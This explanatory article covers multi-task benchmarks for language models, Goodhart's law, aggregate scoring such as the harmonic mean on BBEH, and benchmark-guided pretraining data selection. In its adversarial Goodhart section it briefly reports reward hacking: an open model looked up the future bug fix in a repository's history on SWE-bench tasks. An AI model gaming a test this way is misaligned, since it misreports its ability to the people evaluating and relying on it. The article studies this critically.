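# Broad multi-task benchmarks as selection and training targets for general AI

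## Multi-task benchmarks and Goodhart's law

A benchmark for an AI model is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure abilities they cannot observe directly. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, is a typical benchmark. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, separate it into the ability of interest (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task (short answers to word problems) and the metric (exact match with the official answer). A high score is good evidence of the ability only if the task and the metric represent it well.

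One well-chosen benchmark may be enough to test a system with a single job, such as turning speech into text. General language models are harder to test because people use the same model to write code, summarize contracts and ask about their symptoms. Developers cannot try every use in advance, so they test on a sample. A multi-task suite is a benchmark made up of many different tasks, used to measure breadth of ability. Its aggregate score combines the results on all of them into a single number. Developers hope that a model with a high aggregate score has general capability, meaning ability that carries over to tasks they did not prepare it for.

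Developers also use these scores to choose training data and announce progress, and they increasingly train on tasks of the same kind. As a result, when a score rises, the model may have become more capable in general or only better at the test.

### From GLUE to MMLU

In 2018 most language systems did one task and struggled with unfamiliar data. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) aimed to reward systems that could handle many tasks and unfamiliar data. It combined nine existing English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. One task had 393,000 training examples and another had only 634. A system that learned every task from scratch would do badly on those with few examples, so the benchmark favored systems that carried knowledge over between tasks. A public leaderboard ranked systems by the unweighted average of their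 task scores.

Scores on GLUE rose quickly. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports 63.7 for the strongest early system without pretraining above the level of single words, 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT, 80.2 for Google's BERT, and 88.4 for the best system of July 2019, compared with 87.1 for non-expert humans. Much of this was real progress. GPT and BERT first learned from large amounts of unlabelled text and then adapted to each task, and that method proved useful far beyond GLUE's nine tasks. But even after the aggregate score had passed the human score, a closer test of the same ability still showed a wide gap. On a set of sentence pairs in GLUE that experts had written to probe specific points of logic and grammar, the models reached 0.42 on a scale where humans averaged 0.80.

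The same group responded with SuperGLUE, which has eight harder tasks, weighted equally because its makers had no fair way to weight them differently. About a year later the best systems were again essentially at human level, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a much broader suite, MMLU. It has 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and 15,908 multiple-choice questions that students collected by hand from free online sources. MMLU supplied at most five worked examples per subject, instead of training data for each task as GLUE had, because its makers wanted to measure what a model had learned from pretraining. Guessing yields 25%. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%.

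The makers of these suites described them as research tools, but according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the field had come to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress.

### Where a score guides a decision

Developers use benchmark scores to make decisions throughout a model's training. According to Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the scores determine which mixture of training data they use early on and which checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some stage of training, they pick later. The scores also determine settings such as the learning rate. Lambert estimates that laboratories work to raise their scores on about 50 prioritized tests and publish a subset of those scores at the end. MMLU allows for some of this use by including a separate set of 1,540 questions that developers may use to choose settings.

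Companies also use benchmarks when they release a model, publishing its scores in a table beside those of its rivals. These tables may no longer help much in choosing among the best models. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, Lambert thought their headline scores were too close to decide which one to use.

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, argue that general suites also serve customers badly when they are deciding which model to buy or build on. They cite a Canadian ruling that made Air Canada honor a nonexistent bereavement discount its chatbot had promised a customer. They presume that the chatbot ran on a GPT model with excellent benchmark results, and doubt that any general benchmark would have predicted the failure. Test conversations for each of the airline's own rules might have predicted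 it.

A benchmark score is a selection target when someone uses it to choose among models, checkpoints or training datasets. It is a training target when developers train a model directly to do well on it, or on tasks like those in the benchmark. Training changes the model itself, while picking the best of ten checkpoints leaves all ten unchanged. The distinction blurs over time, because developers use the data that scored best with one model to train the next, and years of repeated selection can shape models much as training does.

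### Four terms for what can go wrong

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Saxon and colleagues point out that a scholar and the answer key would both get 100% on an exam, so a perfect score alone doesn't demonstrate ability. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate, but the shortfall is too large to be explained by coding error.

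A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. GLUE became saturated in little over a year. The practical maximum is often below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. Lambert puts it at 90 to 95% for most benchmarks.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. It can happen by accident, since test questions and training data often come from the same websites. When Lambert and colleagues built the open model Tülu 3 in 2024, they compared popular open training datasets with common tests and found, for instance, that NuminaMath overlapped with MATH, a test of competition problems.

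Training on the test task means using knowledge of the kind of task in a test to train a model, without using the test questions. GSM8K comes with a separate set of training problems in the same style as the test problems, and developers are allowed to train on them. Lambert considers training on these problems a rational choice for a laboratory that does not track its GSM8K score, because they are good data.

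Practice of this kind can raise a score considerably. Hendrycks and colleagues found that UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% on MMLU. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 without such training scored 26.0%, barely above guessing. The two models also differed in other ways, and answering questions is a useful skill in itself, so the gap doesn't show how much of the difference came from general capability and how much from familiarity with the format. Later experiments on MMLU addressed that problem more directly.

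### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once somebody tries to use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Similarly, a benchmark score that tracked general capability when nobody was aiming at it may stop doing so once developers try to raise it.

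Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart, the most basic form, occurs because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure selects partly for its errors. While developing the open model Olmo 3, Lambert's team ran 14 models three times each on the same tests. The standard deviation between runs was 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 0.22 on MMLU. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest GPQA score from ten nearly equal ones is therefore selecting partly for luck, and that checkpoint will probably score a little lower if tested again. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

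In extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops doing so at extreme values. One example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can have a similar effect. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions, asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but Lambert objects that it is probably a solid, probably reactive, and exists only as a handful of atoms made in laboratories. Among weak and middling models, a higher score generally reflects more knowledge. Near the maximum score, many of the remaining questions are faulty, and a model can gain points on those only by reproducing the errors in the answer key.

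Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. For example, the results of two school tests may correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests. A teacher who drills test-taking skills will raise scores on both, but one test then becomes a poorer guide to the other. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the students are not necessarily worse off. For language models, following the required answer format can be a similar skill. According to work that Lambert cites, a format mismatch can lower a model's score from 60% to near zero. More capable models may also be better at following formats without specific training, so format-following and capability would correlate. A developer who trains only format-following raises the score without improving the capability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example in which informative answers tend to be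 long, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length. A model trained to score well with that grader will then write longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. A customer wants a capable model, but the developer wants a sale and knows which scores the customer looks at, so it can publish favourable results without disclosing how it prepared for the benchmarks. Lambert notes that no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it kept out of development and which it worked to improve. The second party can also be the model. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this case aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their own scores. That assumption is out of date. Lambert reports that in 24% of its attempts at SWE-bench's software-repair tasks, one open model searched the project's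 history for the future change that fixed the bug. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without accomplishing the intended task.

These forms correspond roughly to the two uses of a score, selection and training. Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal effects. The causal effect appears only when someone changes the model being tested, so a developer who turns a selection target into a training target adds that risk to the other two.

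### A simple model of a lead

The regressional case has simple mathematics, which gives a first idea of how much a lead on a benchmark is worth. Write a model's score as

S = G + E

where G is general capability, expressed in points on the test, and E is everything specific to the test, including luck, practice with the format and memorized questions. Manheim and Garrabrant use an equation of this form with normally distributed noise. Suppose that across the models under comparison G and E both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other.

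Model A leads model B by some number of points in S. How much of that lead should one expect to find in G? With normal variables the best estimate of G is a straight-line function of S, and the slope of the line is the covariance of G and S divided by the variance of S. Independence makes the covariance of G and S equal to var(G), and the variance of S equal to var(G) + var(E). The expected real share of a lead is therefore

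var(G) / (var(G) + var(E)).

Psychologists who study tests call this ratio reliability. If var(G) is 4 and var(E) is 1, the share is 4/5, and a 10-point lead corresponds to 8 points of general capability. Leading models tend to converge when developers share methods and data. If var(G) falls to 1 as a result and var(E) stays at 1, the share drops to 1/2, and the same 10-point lead corresponds to 5 points. Only the ratio of the variances matters, so variances of 400 and 100 would give the same result as 4 and 1.

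In the second case nobody cheated, and the test is as noisy as before. The lead indicates a smaller difference in G only because there is less real difference between the models. Choosing the model with the higher score still makes sense, since the expected difference in G is positive, but the lead overstates that difference.

Preparation matters in this model mainly when it is uneven. If every developer practises for the test and every model gains five points from it, E rises by five everywhere but its variance stays the same, so a lead is worth as much as before, although comparisons with human scores or older models would be off by five points. If only some developers practise, var(E) grows. If it grows from 1 to 4 while var(G) remains 4, a 10-point lead is again worth only 5.

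*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat and offers the advice to "just use Bayes", which here means shrinking each lead by the ratio above. This requires knowing the variances. A developer can estimate the part of E that is luck by running the test again, but not the part that comes from memorized answers, which will be right every time.

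In this model, averaging many tasks reduces error, which is why developers do it. If each of nine tasks has an error variance of 9 and the errors are independent, the average has an error variance of only 1. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) relies on the same principle: single tests of mathematical reasoning may have problems, but many separate measurements should improve the estimate. But the errors in a suite are seldom independent. All 57 subjects of MMLU are multiple choice, so skill at multiple choice affects the score on every one. If the errors on the nine tasks correlate at 0.25, the error variance of the average is 3 instead of 1, and adding more tasks of the same sort cannot bring it below 2.25. With var(G) at 4, the 10-point lead then implies an expected lead in G of 5.7 points rather than 8. Saxon and colleagues go further, arguing that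 such benchmarks cannot characterize broad capabilities even in aggregate. The arithmetic supports a milder conclusion, that breadth helps to the extent that the tasks have different sources of error.

### What independence leaves out

Independence between G and E is the most doubtful assumption in the model. Developers whose models lag behind may have the strongest reason to prepare for a test, in which case E is high where G is low. When the two can vary together, the share becomes

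(var(G) + cov(G,E)) / (var(G) + var(E) + 2cov(G,E)).

If var(G) = 1, var(E) = 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the share is −0.25, and the model with a 10-point lead is on average 2.5 points less capable. This case is contrived, but it shows that a benchmark can rank models backwards even if its questions stay the same.

The formula suits selection because it describes differences between existing models, but it cannot show what a particular round of training achieved. Suppose one developer gains five points by drilling the answer format, and another gains five by training on a wide range of problems, which also improves the model on other tasks. If G has a variance of 4 and E a variance of 1, the formula gives an estimated gain in G of four points for both, though the actual gain could be zero for the first developer and five for the second. Training on many tasks can raise both G and E, and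 developers need experiments to measure how much it raises each.

The normal distribution is also an assumption. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. On a benchmark, for example, most models might have a small E while a few have memorized half the questions, and those few would rank highest.

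In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and suggest that the harmful regime is plausibly the default under strong optimization. They are writing about loss of control over advanced AI, and their second claim is much less secure than their first. Because the breaking point can't be predicted, developers using benchmarks have to look for it after the fact, usually by keeping some tasks out of training. If a model improves on these held-out tasks as well as on the suite, at least part of the gain was in G.

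## BIG-bench and its two harder replacements

BIG-bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, contains a much wider variety of tasks than MMLU. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 450 authors from 132 institutions, including teams at OpenAI and Google, contributed 204 tasks. The tasks range from physics and software development to childhood development, social bias and film recommendation. Averaging works best when errors come from many separate sources, as they should in a suite this varied.

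Raw scores on such different tasks are hard to compare, so BIG-bench has a common scale on which 0 means poor performance and 100 means very good. Human experts should come close to 100. The best early language models averaged less than 20, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). On some tasks, though, the best model had already beaten the average human rater.

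### Selecting tasks by model failure

In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues selected a difficult subset of BIG-bench and called it BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their selection rules. They dropped tasks that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no score from human raters, or a metric other than multiple choice or exact match. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. They drew up to 250 questions from each of the 23 remaining tasks, 6,511 in all. The tasks include Boolean Expressions, in which a model evaluates a logical formula, and Snarks, in which it has to detect sarcasm.

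Most of these rules are practical, but they make BBH narrower than BIG-bench because exact match cannot grade open-ended writing. The rule about human raters guarantees that models start out below the average rater on every task. Someone unaware of this rule might conclude that models reasoned worse than people in general, when the tasks on which models did well had been excluded.

A model can do badly on a task because it lacks the ability or because the test understates its ability. Selecting tasks by failure lets in both kinds, so BBH probably contains a disproportionate share of tasks that understated what models could do. This is regressional Goodhart in reverse, because selecting the lowest scores partly selects for bad measurement.

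### What step-by-step prompting revealed

Tasks qualified for BBH because models scored low on them when they had to answer directly, without first writing out any working. This is a serious handicap in the task on tracking shuffled objects, where several people keep swapping items and the model must say who ends up with what. A person would probably write down who has what after each swap.

Suzgun and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains examples solved step by step and the model writes out its own steps before it answers. With these prompts, PaLM, a large language model from Google, scored higher than the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, did so on 17. Neither model received further training, so the direct prompt had understated their ability. Because Suzgun and colleagues had selected tasks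 by low scores, BBH contained many tasks on which direct prompting could understate a model's ability.

The worked examples probably showed the model what kind of working to produce rather than supplying some of the ability, since a few examples are unlikely to teach a model logic or arithmetic it has never learned. But they matter in practice, because somebody who typed a question into PaLM without any examples would have got results closer to the direct score. Which score is the better measure depends on how people will use the model.

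The average human rater is a modest standard, and a count of tasks passed ignores the size of the margin. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* cites figures showing that GPT-4, a later and stronger OpenAI model, did about as well as the human or better on 17 of the 23 tasks, the same count as Codex. The equal counts don't show that OpenAI's models had stopped improving, since the margins may have grown and the two evaluations may have used different prompts.

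### Why BBH stopped separating models

BBH became a popular benchmark. Researchers used it to study how performance grows with model size, and Google used it to test Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained on a large collection of tasks. By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on it. *SUPERNOVA* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes BBH as saturated for most modern models.

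A score of 90% on BBH is less impressive than it looks, because guessing earns many points. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers. Random guessing would score about 30% on average on a multiple-choice version of 19 of the tasks, calculated from the numbers of answer options listed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

High chance scores also squeeze models together. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions on a two-option task and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

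k + (1 − k)/2.

On two-choice questions, a model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 90%, and one that knows 84% scores about 92%, so guessing shrinks a four-point difference to two. With 250 questions, the standard error of a score near 90% is about 1.9 points, so a single task of this kind can hardly distinguish the two models. Averaging over all the tasks reduces this error, but guessing still narrows the range of scores.

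Some tasks also had shortcuts. In the geometric shapes task, the model names a shape drawn in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. The letter L in this code stands for a straight line to the next point. The task was meant to test spatial reasoning, which here means working out from the coordinates where the lines go. In BBH a model could count the Ls instead, because a drawing with three Ls was a triangle. Three straight lines can also form an open zigzag, so this rule does not reliably identify triangles elsewhere. A model could get full marks on these questions without spatial reasoning even if it had never seen them before, and checking the training data for copies of BBH would not reveal the problem.

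### Building a test against two models

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, or BBEH (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), replaced each of the 23 tasks with a new one meant to require a similar kind of reasoning at a much higher difficulty. The skills include deduction over many steps, tracking objects through long texts, and learning new rules from examples. Every task has 200 problems except one with 120, for a total of 4,520.

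Kazemi and colleagues set the difficulty of BBEH by testing each task on two of Google's Gemini models and making it harder until both scored below 70%. BBH was also built around tasks that models failed, but Suzgun and colleagues could only choose among existing tasks, while Kazemi and colleagues could revise a task repeatedly in response to what the models got wrong.

The procedure puts the reference models at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally capable models each score 80% on half of the candidate tasks and 60% on the other half, and the tasks one model does well on are unrelated to the tasks the other does well on. A researcher keeps only the tasks on which the first model scores below 70%. The first model averages 60% on those tasks and the second averages 70%, a gap that comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

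Revising tasks instead of discarding them has a similar effect, because the revisions that survive are those the reference models happen to fail. Models closely related to the references may share their weaknesses and be disadvantaged too. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that their method complicates fair comparison. The best reasoning model in their results was OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used to set the difficulty, so its lead over the Gemini models may be somewhat too large. It is impossible to say by how much without a second set of tasks built using OpenAI's models as references. Using references from several developers would have spread the disadvantage more evenly.

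The threshold also affects how to read the low scores at launch. Kazemi and colleagues concluded that models had substantial room for improvement, and their method ensured some of that room by requiring the reference models to score below 70%. But the best general-purpose model at launch answered only 23.9% of the questions correctly, well below what the threshold required.

The new tasks may not test the same skills as the ones they replaced. Making a task harder until a model fails may add a demand the task wasn't meant to make. For example, objects are harder to track through a longer text, but a model may fail because it handles long texts badly. Scores alone don't show which difficulty caused the failure, so the claim that each new task matches its predecessor rests mainly on the designers' judgment.

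### The harmonic mean

When BBEH appeared in February 2025, Kazemi and colleagues gave 9.8% as the headline score of the best general-purpose model and 44.8% as that of the best reasoning model. These figures are harmonic means. The harmonic mean of n task scores is

H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ).

A model that scores 90 on one task and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 2 / (1/90 + 1/10), which is 18. The reciprocal of a small number is large, so the weak task dominates the sum in the denominator. Improving the weak score from 10 to 11 raises the harmonic mean from 18 to 19.6, while improving the strong score from 90 to 91 raises it by only 0.02.

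There is a good argument for scoring a test of general reasoning with the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average, a model can make up for complete failure at one kind of reasoning by doing very well at another. The harmonic mean largely prevents this, so a model needs reasonable scores on every task to do well. It also gives developers a reason to work on their models' worst tasks rather than their best ones. Other suites, such as the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, combine scores differently.

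The drawback of the harmonic mean is that it can depend on very few answers. A single score of zero would make it zero or undefined, so BBEH first adds 1 to every task score. A model that scores 50% on 22 tasks and 0% on the last has an ordinary average of 47.8 but an adjusted harmonic mean of only 16.1. If it got one of the 200 problems in the failed task right, perhaps by a lucky guess, its score on that task would rise to 0.5% and its adjusted harmonic mean to 20.9. The share of all 4,520 questions answered correctly would rise by only 0.02 points.

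A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest harmonic mean may therefore be selecting for luck on one or two tasks. Formatting problems also matter more, since they can push a task score close to zero. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reran BBEH on several models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 7.9% of the problems correctly and had a harmonic mean of 3.1. But in 42.9% of cases, the scoring software could not find a final answer in the model's output. Of the outputs with an answer, about 14% were correct. In some of the other cases, the model may never have reached a conclusion, and in others it may have given an answer in a form the software did not recognize. Training the model to end with a clearly marked answer might raise its score considerably without making it better at reasoning.

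The rerun is evidence that other researchers can reproduce BBEH scores. For both Llama 3.1 8B and a larger model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the harmonic mean came within one point of the value published with the benchmark. This is not evidence that the scores measure general reasoning.

In the abstract of the conference version, published in July 2025, Kazemi and colleagues changed the headline figures to 23.9% for the best general-purpose model and 54.2% for the best reasoning model. These are micro averages, the share of all questions that a model answered correctly regardless of task. The reasoning model scored a little over twice as high as the general-purpose one by the micro average, and more than four and a half times as high by the harmonic mean. Both figures are correct, but the harmonic mean makes the contrast larger because it heavily penalizes uneven performance.

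### Scores since the launch

By July 2026 Google was reporting much higher scores for its Gemma 4 models, which anyone can download and run. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a micro average of 74.4% for the largest model, which has 31 billion parameters. That is 20 points above o3-mini's micro average. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, lists the same figure without saying which average it is. A reader who compared it with o3-mini's original headline score of 44.8%, which is a different kind of average, would overestimate the gain at almost 30 points.

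| Model | Questions correct (micro average) | Adjusted harmonic mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose model at launch | 23.9% | 9.8% | Kazemi and colleagues |
| o3-mini (high), best reasoning model at launch | 54.2% | 44.8% | Kazemi and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.3% | – | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 21.9% | – | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.0% | – | Google DeepMind |
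| Gemma 4 31B | 74.4% | – | Google DeepMind |

The smallest Gemma 4 model, which can run on a phone, came within two points of the best general-purpose model of early 2025. The 12-billion-parameter version nearly matched o3-mini. Gemma 4 31B was only 43rd in the ranking by human voters that Google DeepMind includes in its report, so the best models of mid-2026 would probably have scored higher still on BBEH. Yet *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) describes the scores of the strongest reasoning models as modest.

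Much of the improvement probably comes from reasoning before answering. The Gemma 4 scores are for models in a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, while the model card lists the Gemma 3 score as obtained without it. The jump from 19.3% to 74.4% therefore reflects both a better model and a better way of answering. BBH results similarly improved when Suzgun and colleagues let models write out their steps. Selecting tasks because current models fail them may make such jumps more likely. If many tasks are in a test because the models of one period shared a weakness, a single new method that removes the weakness can raise the score on all of them.

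Google's disclosures don't show how far it prepared for BBEH. The data for the first stage of training ended in January 2025, a month before BBEH became public, and Google DeepMind filtered out benchmark questions, so that data probably contained no copies of BBEH's questions. But the report gives no cutoff date for the data used in later training, which Google DeepMind says it carefully optimized for performance. That later data could have included tasks similar to those in BBEH, or the developers could have chosen settings that raised the score.

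Results on other tests suggest that the gain was not limited to BBEH. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, scores rose from 42.4% to 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and from 20.8% to 89.2% on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The AIME problems appeared about a year after the first-stage data ended. Developers also prepare for science and mathematics tests, so these results are weaker evidence than a held-out task would provide, but they make it unlikely that the gain came only from practice for BBEH.

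The micro average cannot show whether the model still has severe weaknesses. With 23 tasks of nearly equal size, a model could reach 74.4% by scoring about 81% on 21 of them and zero on the other two. Its adjusted harmonic mean would be about 10. Google DeepMind published no harmonic mean or task-by-task results for Gemma 4, so its score could reflect anything from similar scores on every task to complete failure on a couple of them.

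BBEH has the opposite problem for small models, many of which score close to chance. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a method for generating large numbers of artificial reasoning tasks and training a model on them. A model of about 7 billion parameters trained this way scored 14.29% on BBEH, about three points higher than the ordinary instruction-following model used for comparison, a relative gain of roughly 27%. *ReSyn* presents this as a sign that the training carried over to harder problems. BBEH is a sensible test of such transfer because its tasks were not among those the method generated.

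But the comparison model had scored below a trivial rule that always gives each task's most common correct answer. At that level, a model can gain points by producing valid answers more often, or by favoring common ones, without reasoning any better. ReSyn checked for this partly by testing each pair of models task by task, to see whether the gain came from a few tasks or many. Developers who want to compare training methods without much compute usually do so on small models, where a test hard enough to challenge the best systems may measure little more than noise.

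## Choosing pretraining data by benchmark average

Developers also use small models to choose pretraining data for large models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in trillions of words, mostly from the web. Training the full-size model on every candidate dataset would be too expensive, so developers usually train the same small model on each one, score the results on a set of benchmarks, and keep the dataset with the highest average for the large model. Researchers call these experiments data ablations.

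The large model may never see a test question, but the benchmarks have influenced its training data. A dataset can be chosen because it makes models more capable in general, or because it contains a lot of the kind of text the benchmarks draw on. Many developers treat their methods for choosing data as trade secrets, so the best evidence comes from projects that published their experiments.

### FineWeb

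FineWeb is a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built it from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of processing the pages by training models of 1.71 billion parameters that differ only in their data. The researchers trained two models on different random samples of each version of the data and averaged their scores to reduce the effect of chance. Tests of filters used 28 billion tokens per model, and confirmation runs used 350 billion.

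The average covered eight benchmarks. MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA test mostly school and academic knowledge. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. CommonsenseQA, PIQA, SIQA and WinoGrande test everyday common sense.

The experiments revealed a mistake in how Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates. Removing repeated pages usually helps, so they first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, but the models barely improved. To find out why, they trained one model on the 10% of a 2013 snapshot that had survived and another on text that had been removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving pages had more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages had stayed online and turned up again in later snapshots. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately kept five times as much text and gave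 better scores.

The benchmarks distinguished less clearly between finer choices. Penedo and colleagues tested 16 filters, such as one that drops pages on which few lines end in punctuation, and the average scores all fell between 42.0 and 42.9. They adopted three of the filters, but with differences this small, luck probably influenced which three, as regressional Goodhart predicts. Together, the three still raised the average by about 1%.

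### Preferring educational text

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 on how useful they would be for teaching up to grade-school level. Penedo and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict these scores and ran it on all of FineWeb. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original.

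The small model trained on this subset scored 37% on MMLU instead of 33%, and 57% on ARC instead of 46%. Its OpenBookQA score also rose markedly. But its average over all eight benchmarks rose by only about 2%. If the benchmarks count equally, the gains on MMLU and ARC add almost two points to the average, so the other six had roughly no net gain. Penedo and colleagues chose the cutoff of 3 as a compromise between performance on the knowledge tests and on others such as HellaSwag.

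They also measured the two models' perplexity on text from many different sources. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Type of text | Perplexity after FineWeb | Perplexity after FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia, mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
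| Code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets labeled white | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets labeled African American | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The filter made the model better at predicting academic writing but worse at predicting informal writing, with the largest decline on tweets labeled African American. It also reduced the share of pages about business, finance, law, entertainment and travel. These losses could matter for chatbots, because people write to them informally and ask about law and travel. Some of the decline hardly matters, such as the model's worse predictions of posts from misogynist forums, and a model that predicts tweets badly may still understand them. The benchmark average improved, so a developer who looked only at that would have missed all of these losses.

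### DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM*, or DCLM, turned data selection into a competition. Entrants choose text from a pool of up to 240 trillion tokens, and the training method stays fixed so that only the data can make a difference. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set five scales, with models from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and ran 416 experiments of their own. They test each model on 53 tasks, but their main guide is a "core" average of 22 tasks that give stable results even for small models. Each task score becomes

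(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score earns 1. An accuracy of 70% counts as 0.4 on a task with two options and 0.6 on one with four. This prevents tasks with few options from inflating the average.

The best filter Li and colleagues tested was a simple classifier that selects text resembling either instructions with answers or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept the top 10% of pages. In a test with 6.9-billion-parameter models, this gave a core average of 41.0 on a scale of 100, compared with 35.7 for a classifier that selected text resembling Wikipedia. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing training data. Both results support testing filters over relying on intuition, since most people would have guessed that Wikipedia was the better model of good text.

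The winning examples resemble test questions with answers, so some of the gain could be specific to tests. The 31 tasks outside the core offer a partial check. If all 53 tasks count equally, the published averages imply that models scored about 7 on these 31 with either classifier, so the advantage was almost entirely in the core. But 7 is close to guessing, and models that weak could hardly have shown a difference. When Li and colleagues trained models of the same size on twice as many tokens, their dataset beat FineWeb-Edu by 48.9 to 41.9 on the core and by about 20 to 12 on the other tasks. This is good evidence of transfer, although Li and colleagues could also see the scores on the other tasks, so those tasks were not strictly held out.

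The final model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computation. Contamination does not seem to explain the result, since in a separate run the score was slightly higher after text that overlapped with MMLU questions was removed (52.7% instead of 51.8%).

Hugging Face later compared the two datasets for a small model of its own. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, while the DCLM data did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. Li and colleagues had found the DCLM data ahead on MMLU, by 50.8% to 37.3%, so each team found its own dataset better on that benchmark. Both results could be right, because which dataset does better on a benchmark can depend on the size of the model and how the test presents its questions.

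### How often the small-scale winner wins again

Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data at several scales. The correlation with scores at 6.9 billion parameters was 0.84 for scores at the smallest scale and 0.96 for scores at 1.4 billion parameters. The smallest models are useful even though their predictions are imperfect, because training one takes 26 hours on a single high-end chip, compared with 3,700 hours for one of the large ones.

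A correlation does not show how often a developer would choose wrongly. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, measured this by doing what developers normally cannot afford, which is to train the larger model on every candidate. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used 25 datasets, including FineWeb-Edu, several variants of the DCLM data, and versions of Ai2's own Dolma with code or Reddit removed. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and scored them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Their measure is

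decision accuracy = pairs ranked the same way at both sizes / all pairs.

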